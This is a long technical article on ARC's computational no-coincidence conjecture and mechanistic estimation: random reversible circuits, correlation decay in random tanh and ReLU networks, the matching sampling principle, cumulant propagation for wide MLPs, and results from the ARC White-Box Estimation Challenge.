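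If C has P, it isn't a false alarm, so f(C) also has P and both pieces of advice exist. If C is a false alarm, f(C) has a hit, and V accepts f(C) only if f(C) is also a false alarm. The extra assumption, which De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity, is that f can always be chosen so that this second check catches at least a fixed fraction δ of the false alarms. After m rounds, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ. With δ = 0.1, 88 rounds bring it below one in a million.

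If each translation squares the size of the circuit, 88 rounds multiply the exponent in the running time by 2⁸⁸. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed error rate, but the method can't bring the error rate to zero, so it doesn't show that NP = coNP.

Hilton finds the amplified conjecture plausible in itself but sees no reason yet to believe the extra assumption. One reason for doubt is that f(C) is the output of a translation program and may look nothing like a random circuit. The conjecture limits false alarms only among random circuits, so V could accept everything the program produces, and the second check would then catch no false alarms. De Bona suggests that translating through satisfiability might remove whatever made V accept the original circuit, but nobody has tested this.

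### Related ideas in complexity theory

Two well-known hypotheses, like the no-coincidence conjecture, concern a test that separates exceptional objects from random ones. The differences are which objects come with advice and whether the test is conjectured to exist.

One is about refuting random 3-SAT formulas. A refutation algorithm must output "unsatisfiable" for most random formulas with many more clauses than variables, but never for a satisfiable one. Uriel Feige hypothesized in 2002 that no polynomial-time algorithm meets both requirements when the number of clauses is a large constant times the number of variables. *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) classes this as a claim about the hardness of random tautologies, since the negation of an unsatisfiable formula is always true.

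Here the satisfiable formulas correspond to the circuits with P. With advice, the problem would be trivial, because the advice could be a satisfying assignment, which is short and easy to check, and most random formulas don't have one. Circuits with P are harder to recognize because P requires that something not exist.

The other hypothesis, due to Steven Rudich, concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string. A generator can fool ordinary tests but fail against one that receives advice. Rudich conjectured that some generators resist even these tests, meaning that any test that rejects all of the generator's outputs, whatever the advice, accepts only a tiny share of all strings. *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property* (2026) uses this conjecture to derive a result about proof systems. The advice here would have to show that a string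 is not one of the generator's outputs, whereas in the no-coincidence conjecture it shows that a circuit is exceptional.

| | Exceptional objects | What the test must do | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-coincidence conjecture | circuits with P | accept each of them with some advice; accept at most 1% of random circuits with any advice | such a test exists |
| Feige's hypothesis | satisfiable formulas | never call one unsatisfiable; call most random formulas unsatisfiable, without advice | no such test exists |
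| Rudich's conjecture | outputs of a generator | accept none of them with any advice; accept more than a tiny share of random strings with some advice | for some generator, no such test exists |

Neither of the other two hypotheses is known to settle the no-coincidence conjecture.

### Objections

Plain sampling, which undermined ARC's first version of the conjecture, no longer works. With n = 100, a billion random inputs ending in 100 zeros would reveal a hit in a typical circuit with probability only about 10⁻²¹. But V can also read the circuit's gates, and a more sophisticated way of choosing inputs might find hits in most random circuits. ARC accepts that this could trivialize the conjecture and says it would then revise the statement.

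The conjecture could also be true for a reason unrelated to explanations, because it doesn't require the advice to describe the circuit's structure. ARC would like a verifier whose decisions rest on a structural explanation, but it has no formal definition of such an explanation and regards the 99% condition as an imperfect substitute. It thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. If so, a proof of the conjecture would be weaker evidence for Gowers's principle than a refutation would be against it.

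The choice of random circuits also matters, because some choices make the conjecture trivial. A reader of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps the all-zeros input to itself, which is a hit. If random circuits contained only these gates, V could reject all such circuits and accept everything else. Using only two-bit gates would also make the conjecture trivial. Each output bit would be an XOR of some input bits, possibly flipped, so V could use linear algebra to decide whether there is a hit. ARC's distribution avoids both problems because it uses all 40,320 three-bit gates.

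Other choices would make the conjecture too strong. If exactly 1% of random circuits had P, V would have to accept all of these and reject every other circuit. ARC answers that the conjecture is about natural distributions, in which circuits with P are exceptionally rare. ARC expects the details to matter little as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well.

A more basic objection is that some facts are true without any short explanation. One reader cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some true statements have only extremely long proofs, and argued that such statements are typical in mathematics. Hilton replied that V does not have to check proofs and that most of these facts aren't surprising. For example, a randomly chosen program running for 15,000 steps without stopping needs no explanation. This reply is convincing for individual examples, but it doesn't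 show that every surprising fact about a circuit has a short explanation.

Another reader asked why a circuit drawn at random from all circuits of a given depth that have P should have a short explanation. ARC reports that when it tried this with small circuits, the structure responsible for P was immediately obvious. This is only weak support, since small circuits may have too few gates to obscure the structure, and the counting argument above applies only to large n.

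Long circuits for simple functions are a harder test of the conjecture. Many circuits compute the same function as a NOT gate on every wire, and all of them have P, however complicated they look. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues base a method for scrambling programs on the assumption that long random reversible circuits with a known function are pseudorandom in a certain sense. If no efficient program could distinguish these circuits from ordinary random ones, V could not succeed without advice. That wouldn't refute the conjecture, which requires only that suitable advice exists, but no general argument shows that it exists for these circuits.

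### Could anyone prove or refute it?

If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so an unconditional refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP. It would also prove that P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP. A refutation that assumes P ≠ NP, or some stronger hypothesis from cryptography, could be much easier.

Presenting a list of circuits with a proof that they all have P also would not refute the conjecture. We can extend any verifier with a rule that accepts ordinary mathematical proofs of P(C), and this rule never accepts a circuit that lacks P. A single proof that covers an infinite family of circuits would then serve as short advice for each of them. A refutation would have to show that every verifier misses some circuits with P, without supplying such a proof for the missed circuits.

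A proof may also be impossible because it would have to rule out that some enormous circuit has P by luck alone. ARC doubts that this can be done, however unlikely such a circuit is. It therefore thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, meaning that mathematicians could neither prove nor disprove it from the standard axioms of set theory. ARC still considers it realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works, even if nobody can prove that it does.

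Opinion on the conjecture is divided, though ARC says that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false, and De Bona leans the same way. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted it, and ARC has not worked on it directly for some time. On December 4, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a different ARC conjecture, about whether mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than random sampling. This ended a related effort on which ARC had spent about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now think it was a mistake to put so much effort into a formal problem that AI systems would probably soon be able to solve.

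## Random neural networks: a version of the conjecture closer to practice

Random reversible circuits are not used in practice, so a natural next step is to state the conjecture for neural networks. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025; revised January 2026) does this for networks with random weights. Dunbar and Aaronson first needed random networks that behave like random functions, and many do not. In deep random ReLU networks, the outputs on different inputs become more alike with each layer, which is almost the same problem that deep random circuits of AND and OR gates have.

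### How correlations change from layer to layer

Suppose every layer has n neurons, every weight is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero, and the neurons add no constants. Each input is a list of n numbers whose squares average 1, such as a list of 1s and −1s. A neuron uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum for each of two inputs. In the first layer, the correlation between these two sums over the random choice of weights is the average product of the inputs' corresponding coordinates. If two lists of 1s and −1s agree in three quarters of their places, the correlation is therefore 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

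In a very wide network, the correlation k in one layer determines the correlation in the next:

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²].

Here σ is the activation function, E denotes an average, z is a standard Gaussian, and z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation k. The denominator comes from the scaling of the weights, which Dunbar and Aaronson choose to keep the sums about the same size in every layer. A common initialization method for real networks does the same.

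For ReLU, the formula becomes

C(k) = (√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)) / π,

which turns 0.5 into (0.866 + 1.047)/π = 0.61. The correlation rises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so they have a positive average that all inputs share. We can remove this average by subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.399, from every ReLU output. At k = 0.5, the average product before the shift is 0.3045 and the average square is 0.5. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.1592, from both gives 0.1453/0.3408 = 0.43, so the correlation now falls. Repeating the calculation gives:

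| Layers | ReLU | Shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Dunbar and Aaronson's main theorem is that, for any two inputs that are not multiples of each other, correlations shrink to zero exponentially fast in the number of layers if and only if σ is nonlinear and E[σ(z)] = 0. Tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, meets this condition because its positive and negative halves cancel. ReLU and GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, do not, but either one meets the condition after a suitable shift. This fits earlier findings that random ReLU networks tend to compute simple functions and random tanh networks complex ones.

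### Why the mean decides

The proof writes σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. If z₁ and z₂ have correlation k, the average product of two different Hermite polynomials, one evaluated at z₁ and the other at z₂, is zero. For the i-th polynomial paired with itself, it is i!·kⁱ. All the cross terms therefore vanish, which leaves

C(k) = w₀ + w₁k + w₂k² + w₃k³ + ...

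where wᵢ = aᵢ²·i!/E[σ(z)²] and aᵢ is the coefficient of the i-th polynomial in σ. These numbers are never negative, and they add up to 1. For ReLU the series starts 0.318 + 0.5k + 0.159k². Shifting ReLU to zero mean deletes the constant term and divides the rest by 0.682, which gives 0.733k + 0.233k² and some small terms.

The constant term w₀ is the squared mean of σ divided by its mean square, so it is zero exactly when the mean is zero, and then C(0) = 0. For k between 0 and 1, the higher powers of k are all smaller than k, so C(k) is smaller than k and the correlation falls with each layer. A negative correlation shrinks in size for the same reason. Once k is small, only the linear term matters, and each layer multiplies the correlation by w₁, which is 0.73 for shifted ReLU and about 0.93 for tanh.

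If the mean isn't zero, C(0) is positive, so even uncorrelated inputs become correlated. Dunbar and Aaronson use the convexity of C to show that all correlations strictly between −1 and 1 then converge to a single positive value, which is 1 for ReLU. The nonlinearity condition is needed because σ(z) = z has mean zero but gives C(k) = k, so correlations never change.

Very similar inputs take more layers to separate. Two lists of 1s and −1s of length n that differ in one place start with a correlation of 1 − 2/n. Under tanh, the gap between the correlation and 1 grows by a factor of about 1.18 per layer at first, so the depth needed for the gap to become large grows at least in proportion to log n. With n = 1,000, it takes roughly 40 layers.

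### The conjecture for tanh networks

Dunbar and Aaronson's Conjecture 5.1 is about random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n neurons per layer and depth proportional to log n. The outputs are the last layer's weighted sums, before any activation function. The property P(C) is that no input of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. The verifier V and its advice must meet the same requirements as in the conjecture for circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

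As stated, it is almost certainly false, because P is not rare. For any one input, each output number is negative with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so all n are negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the expected number of hits is exactly one. If the inputs behaved independently, the chance of no hits would be

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e,

or about 37%. V would have to accept all of these networks while rejecting 99% of networks overall, which is impossible. Dunbar and Aaronson do not discuss this problem, so neither this calculation nor the repair proposed below is theirs.

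The outputs on different inputs are not quite independent. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the network has no added constants, the output on −x is the negative of the output on x. The 2ⁿ inputs therefore form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs, and a pair contains a hit if the output on x is all negative or all positive, which has probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. The chance of no hits is then (1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ⁻¹), which is again about 1/e.

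A second argument uses symmetry instead of independence between inputs. Reversing the signs of all the weights into one output neuron reverses that output's sign on every input, and the reversed network is exactly as likely as the original. All patterns of n output signs, including "all negative", are therefore equally likely to be missing, so the probability of P equals the average share of the 2ⁿ sign patterns that a random network never produces. For this to be below 1%, a typical network would have to match inputs to sign patterns almost one to one, as a reversible circuit does, and nothing about random weights would make it do so.

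Correlations between inputs can make P even more common. If the network has only one layer, C(x) is a random matrix times x, and looking for an all-negative output is a problem from statistical physics called the binary perceptron. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated in 1989 that hits typically exist only if there are fewer than about 0.83n outputs, so almost every one-layer network with n outputs has P. The expected number of hits is still one because a few networks have a very large number of them.

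Requiring V to reject 99% of the networks that lack P, instead of 99% of all networks, might not save the conjecture. V would then need to separate networks that avoided a hit by luck from networks that were slightly less lucky, and there may be no structure that distinguishes them. Alignment Research Center researchers said in a reply to a reader that they would probably have to abandon their own conjecture if P turned out not to be rare for circuits, because P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

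### A possible repair

The simplest fix is to look at only the first n/2 outputs and call an input a hit if they are all negative. Each input is then a hit with probability 2^(−n/2), so we expect 2^(n/2) hits. If hits were independent across inputs, the probability of no hits would be about e^(−2^(n/2)).

For n = 40, this gives about a million expected hits, and the probability of getting none is about 2^(−1,500,000). A network with 30 layers of 40 neurons and 16-bit weights takes 40 × 40 × 30 × 16 = 768,000 bits to specify. There are therefore 2^768,000 such networks, too few for us to expect any to have P by chance. The original conjecture for circuits relies on the same comparison. The one-layer case also supports the repair, since n/2 is well below Krauth and Mézard's limit of 0.83n.

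As with reversible circuits, hits are too rare for V to succeed by simply running the network on random inputs. (If P looked at only ten outputs, a few thousand runs would be enough and V would need no advice.)

Some networks have the repaired property P for an obvious reason. If the weights into the second output neuron are the exact negatives of those into the first, the two outputs can never both be negative. The advice could give the two neurons' positions, and V would compare their weights. Random networks almost never contain such a pair. The repaired conjecture is that networks with P for any other reason also contain some structure that V can detect with short advice.

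When the network has twice as many inputs as outputs, the repaired conjecture resembles ARC's second attempt at a conjecture for circuits, which failed because random circuits merge their inputs. Zero-mean activation functions are meant to prevent this merging in neural networks.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even the repaired version of Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem does not establish that P is rare. It relies on an approximation from a 2022 book by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin. That approximation treats a wide network as nearly Gaussian and expands its deviation from Gaussian in powers of 1/n. Dunbar and Aaronson keep the first correction and ignore terms of order 1/n² and smaller. They also hold the set of inputs fixed as the width grows, whereas P concerns 2ⁿ inputs at once.

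Adding layers reduces the correlations but can also enlarge the corrections. According to Dunbar and Aaronson, keeping the corrections as small as the correlations requires a width exponential in the depth for most activation functions. The depth can therefore be only about log n. At that depth, correlations that shrink exponentially with depth shrink only like a power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n², so the outputs are only polynomially close to independent.

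An additive error of 1/n is too coarse for events as rare as a hit. With n = 1,000, the error is 0.001, while a hit in the repaired version has probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Reversible circuits do much better, as Gay and colleagues proved that they can have exponentially small dependence between outputs at polynomial size. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge this advantage and note that neural networks might need exponential width to match it.

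### Low loss as the coincidence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is ultimately interested in a different surprising fact, that trained networks predict their training data so well. A language model's loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that guesses uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8, using natural logarithms, while the smallest trained GPT-2 has a loss of roughly 3 on web text. ARC wants to know which properties of the weights produce such a difference.

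A reader of ARC's post sketched a no-coincidence conjecture for transformers. A computable process generates random text with much less entropy than uniformly random tokens, and P(T) is the property that transformer T has low average loss on this text. The requirements for V are as before. The reader argued that testing T on a few texts can't trivialize the conjecture, because P(T) is only about average loss and a few bad predictions don't refute it.

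But V only has to tell transformers with low loss apart from random ones, not refute P, and a single text may be enough for that. If the process is fast, the advice can be the random choices that generate one text on which T has low loss. Such a text exists whenever the average loss is low, whereas a random transformer is unlikely to have low loss on any text. If its scores for the 50,257 tokens are roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, even the most likely token gets a probability of only about 0.1%, so a text made entirely of most likely tokens would have a loss of about 7. The sketched conjecture is therefore probably true for the same uninteresting reason as ARC's first attempt, where V could run a circuit on a few inputs.

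A more useful version would require the advice to account for how low the loss is, which is closer to what ARC means by an explanation. Another reader asked whether "the network has learned a compressed lookup table of its data" would count as an explanation. ARC's best guess was that an explanation would model the distribution of the network's activations, and that this model would contain learned regularities, such as "Obama" usually following "Barack". ARC researchers think the length of the advice in their circuit conjecture could be nearly linear in the size of the circuit, so a comparable explanation for a network with a billion weights might have billions of entries. ARC requires only that an algorithm can use the explanation, not that a person can understand it.

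The reader objected that an explanation of low loss would consist mostly of facts the network had memorized. In the reader's view, the hard parts of alignment are recognizing catastrophic outputs and anticipating inputs unlike any in the data. ARC's framework assumes that someone else supplies the catastrophe detector and the input distribution, so a good explanation of low loss would solve neither problem.

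### From random weights to trained weights

Training removes, by design, the independence that Dunbar and Aaronson prove. A classifier has to give the same label to two photographs of a cat, so its outputs on them must be strongly related. The theorem's independence is also defined over random draws of the weights, whereas a trained network has a single set of weights that gradient descent selected because of what the network does on the data.

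The 99% condition gives little protection when V is applied to trained networks. It limits how often V accepts random networks, and trained networks are a negligible share of those. V could therefore satisfy the condition and still accept every trained network, because training leaves detectable patterns in the weights. Acceptance would then show only that a trained network has some structure, which was already known, and not that this structure prevents a catastrophic output. An auditor needs a method that gives accurate estimates for the particular network being audited.

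Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares building such a method to a proof by induction. The base case is networks at initialization. The inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much more difficult, is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights. So far, ARC has worked mainly on small cases. These include random networks and trained networks with two layers (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025, *Competing with sampling*).

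For larger networks, the Alignment Research Center hopes to monitor training, detect structure as it enters the network, and convert it into advice for an estimator. The no-coincidence conjecture requires only that suitable advice exist. Under this plan, someone must also find the advice, but they would have a record of how the structure arose, which a verifier given only the finished network would not have.

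## Random networks and formulas where calculation beats sampling

The no-coincidence conjecture is about a yes/no verdict, but an auditor needs a numerical estimate. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC could test this goal on one kind of network at a time. The output probability p is one such average, taken over an output that equals 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't.

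Neyman and colleagues show how structure can help estimate the probability p that a detector fires, when it fires only if three independent conditions all hold. If each condition has probability one in a million, p is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling the detector would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can instead estimate each one's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs for a rough answer.

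### The matching sampling principle

The formal version is about networks M_θ(c, x), where θ is the list of weights, x is a random input and c is a random context. For a chatbot, c could be the system prompt and x the user's message. The principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

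- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(T/ε²), where T is the time that one run of the network takes.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic.

E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. Averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random runs takes about as long as G is allowed to take, and the expected squared error of that average equals the right-hand side of the inequality. With ε = 0.01, G has to be as accurate as an average of 10,000 samples.

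ARC's first attempt, which had no context c, was useless because π could contain the average output and G could copy it. With a random c, each context has its own average, and π is too short to list them all. G needs to be accurate only on average over c. This is because c might encode an arbitrary program, and a π that does not depend on c could not explain every program.

The limit on the length of π comes from the same intuition as Gowers's principle. Neyman and colleagues argue that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its description could contain.

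The case for the principle uses a circuit with 100 input bits. A crude calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that sampling can detect after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, π can describe the resulting correlation. Alternatively, the output may depend on only ten of the bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their settings. Nothing explains the 49% in that case, but π can list the ten bits, and G can then compute the output for all 1,024 settings.

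If G has time for only 512 of those settings, it should assume that the rest split evenly, and it will do only slightly better than sampling. The principle therefore requires G only to match sampling. The ARC conjecture that an OpenAI model refuted in December 2026 required strictly better performance. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

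### The meaning of "mechanistic"

The principle would be trivial without its third condition, because sampling meets the other two. The third condition requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Informally, a mechanistic estimator derives the average from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

Suppose π supports an initial estimate of zero and gives no other information. G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the output for only those 100 inputs. If the network always outputs 1, π must contain an explanation of why before G can return 1.

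A mechanistic estimator can still make random choices. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of averaging a function over all numbers up to 2³⁰, where the function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. The estimator can evaluate the function at a million random points and add up the results, but it must divide the total by 2³⁰ rather than by a million.

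Replacing "mechanistic" with "deterministic" would not capture the idea, because a deterministic program can run the network on a fixed list of pseudorandom inputs and treat them as representative. Until someone finds a better definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole. Researchers can still check whether a particular algorithm they all regard as mechanistic does as well as sampling.

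### Why the hardness results do not rule it out

Estimating p within a factor of two is NP-hard, but the principle requires less. It limits only additive error, measured as mean squared error averaged over c, and it lets G use advice. All three differences weaken its guarantee when p is tiny.

For a network with a 0/1 output, ignoring c for now, the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small, so the principle allows a typical error of up to about ε√p. With p = 10⁻⁹ and the time for a million samples, this is 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, so an estimate 30 times too high is good enough. An estimate of zero is also good enough whenever p is below about ε², as it is here. The principle requires G to distinguish p = 2⁻ⁿ from p = 0 only when 1/ε² is around 2ⁿ, which gives G enough time to try every input. The principle therefore doesn't provide a fast way to decide satisfiability.

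Averaging over c weakens the guarantee further. Suppose p is 1/2 in half of the contexts and 10⁻⁹ in the other half. If G has enough time for a million samples, the guarantee allows a mean squared error of up to 10⁻⁶ × 1/8. If G is exact in the first half, its typical error in the second half can be 0.0005, which is 500,000 times the true probability. G can also have large errors on contexts that encode very hard formulas, if those contexts are rare enough.

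The advice may contain facts that nobody knows how to compute, and G does not have to check them. Neyman and colleagues defend this with a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusual by luck. No structure explains the result, so π can only assert it. They suggest that if G had to verify π, it would need more time by a factor of the length of θ, which is at least 124 million for the smallest GPT-2. Someone who receives advice implying that p is below 10⁻¹² therefore has no guarantee that G would notice if it were false. The verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture, by contrast, must reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it receives. (ARC also has a version of the matching sampling principle in which an algorithm must find π during training.)

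### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC has made the most progress on problems where θ is empty and everything that varies is part of c. The first such problem was to estimate the probability that a random point x in n dimensions lies in all of k random half-spaces. Each half-space is defined by a random vector v and contains the points where v·x ≥ 0, which lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The probability that x lies in all k half-spaces is also the probability that all k neurons of a random one-layer ReLU network are active (or at exactly zero). Averaged over the vectors, it equals 2⁻ᵏ.

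The algorithm represents the half-spaces considered so far by a polynomial in x:

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply by the function that is 1 inside the next half-space and 0 outside it.
3. Replace the product with the polynomial of degree at most d that is closest to it in mean squared error.
4. After the last half-space, return the polynomial's exact average.

The degree d is the largest whole number with nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². If n = 100 and there is time for a million samples (1/ε² = 10⁶), d is 3.

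Two half-spaces with unit normal vectors v₁ and v₂ illustrate the method. For Gaussian x, the best degree-1 approximation to the first half-space's indicator function is 0.5 + 0.399(v₁·x). Multiplying this by the second half-space's indicator function and averaging over x gives 0.25 + 0.159(v₁·v₂) as the estimated probability that x lies in both. If v₁·v₂ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592, and the exact answer is 0.26594. A constant approximation gives 0.25, so the linear term accounts for nearly all of the correlation.

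Fitting the polynomials by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. Using Hermite polynomials reduces the time to about k(log 1/ε)²/ε², compared with kn/ε² for sampling. Neyman and colleagues report that the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice.

For tiny probabilities, such a calculation can be much better than the principle requires. With 40 half-spaces in 10,000 dimensions, p is about 2⁻⁴⁰, or 9 × 10⁻¹³. Even the crudest version, with d = 0, returns exactly 2⁻⁴⁰, and a short variance calculation shows that this is typically within about 18% of p for the particular vectors drawn. Sampling would need about 34 trillion points to be as accurate.

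ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from May 2026, extends the method to other problems in which the output is a product of many simple random factors. The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. The distribution of the remaining factors determines which features of the current product are likely to affect the final average, so the algorithm can discard the others.

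In random 3-SAT, the factors are clauses. Write x₁ = 1 for true and x₁ = −1 for false. The clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) then becomes

7/8 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/8 − (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/8 + x₁x₂x₃/8.

Keeping only the constant 7/8 treats the clauses as independent, which gives an estimate of 49/64 for the probability that two clauses are both true. If the clauses share only the variable x₁, including the linear terms gives the exact probability. These terms add 1/64 when x₁ has the same sign in both clauses, giving 25/32, and subtract 1/64 when it has opposite signs, giving 3/4.

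ARC reports that its methods for half-spaces and random 3-SAT match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. For 3-SAT, this standard can be easy to meet. For example, a random formula with 100 variables and 420 clauses has an average p of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵, so an estimate of zero matches sampling with any feasible number of samples. The 3-SAT result doesn't apply to the specially constructed formulas used in the NP-hardness proofs.

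Permanents show even more clearly that an estimate can beat sampling without being informative. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products, one for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column. If the entries are random 1s and −1s, each product has an expected value of zero and the products are pairwise uncorrelated. Estimating their average as zero then has a mean squared error of 1/n!, while averaging N randomly chosen products has an error of about 1/N. For n = 20, sampling would need more than 2 × 10¹⁸ products to beat the zero estimate, which requires no computation and reveals nothing about the particular matrix. ARC describes this case as trivial.

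For random matrices of 0s and 1s, ARC's method still performs worse than sampling. It performs even worse compared with the random-walk algorithm of Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda, which works for every matrix of 0s and 1s.

The half-space method also depends on symmetry. Neyman and colleagues had no general solution for vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with arbitrary correlations between coordinates, or for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm.

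### Wide random networks

The most developed result is by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next. They study MLPs with n neurons per layer, independent Gaussian weights and Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over inputs, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson held the inputs fixed and averaged over weights.

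The algorithm, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. It carries a summary of the distribution of each layer's values forward through the network. The summary consists of cumulants: the first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The version that stops at second order works as follows:

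1. Start with the input, whose means are 0, variances 1 and covariances 0.
2. At a weight matrix W, replace the list of means μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a layer of ReLUs, treat each weighted sum as Gaussian and use standard formulas for the mean and variance of its ReLU. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the probabilities that each of them is active.
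4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output, and return its mean.

For example, if two weighted sums have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, their ReLUs have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Step 3 gives an estimate of 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025 for the covariance of the ReLUs, and the exact value is 0.0258. The Gaussian assumption is reasonable in a wide network because each weighted sum has many weakly related terms.

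Tracking cumulants up to order K brings the mean squared error down to about 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough ε, their best version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, and the accuracy is an average over random weights. Their experiments used ReLU, and they got similar results with GELU and tanh. (For those two functions they approximate certain one-dimensional averages by evaluating a formula at 100 fixed points, which they concede is arguably not mechanistic.)

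They tested widths from 4 to 256, depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and values of K from 1 to 4. The reference values came from 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, the savings in arithmetic operations depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times more efficient |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times more efficient |
| 8 | less efficient once K reaches 4 |

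Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of at most about 10. Cumulant propagation did poorly in narrow networks, and raising K sometimes made it worse. The savings are in operation counts rather than running time, and Hilton notes that the unoptimized code often takes longer than sampling.

### Rare outputs and greater depth

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last layer of ReLUs with a step function that outputs 1 if a weighted sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3. They used 205 random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, tracked cumulants up to third order, and gave sampling a similar amount of computation, enough for N = 5,695 samples.

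Sampling was worse than always guessing zero once the probability p fell below 1/N, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times smaller, near 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30%. Sampling would need about six million runs to match that accuracy, or roughly 1,100 times as much computation. Cumulant propagation remained the best method tested until p was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. For the smallest probabilities tested, no method did much better than guessing zero.

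The method eventually loses accuracy because the far tail of a distribution is very sensitive to small departures from a Gaussian. If a weighted sum has a slight skew of 0.1, the usual third-order correction raises the estimated chance of landing three standard deviations above the mean by 44%. At five standard deviations it triples the estimate, and by then the fourth- and higher-order terms may matter too. The theorem limits additive error, so it doesn't guarantee relative accuracy this far out. The results are still encouraging, because the method gave useful estimates for events that would probably never have occurred in a test using the same amount of computation.

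Depth is a more immediate problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. The error from sampling does not grow this way with depth. In mid-2026 ARC and the platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to find better algorithms, which could use sampling, calculation or both. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling.

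The contest's first full phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, which closed on October 17, the organizers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's own third-order method shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32 layers, where the method was also unstable. Small errors in the estimated means persisted from layer to layer without growing or fading, so they accumulated. Calculation could still supplement sampling. One entrant cut a sampler's error by a factor of 2.4 by using calculated averages from the sixth layer to correct for unrepresentative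 samples. The most accurate entries were unpublished, so the survey does not show what the best methods were.

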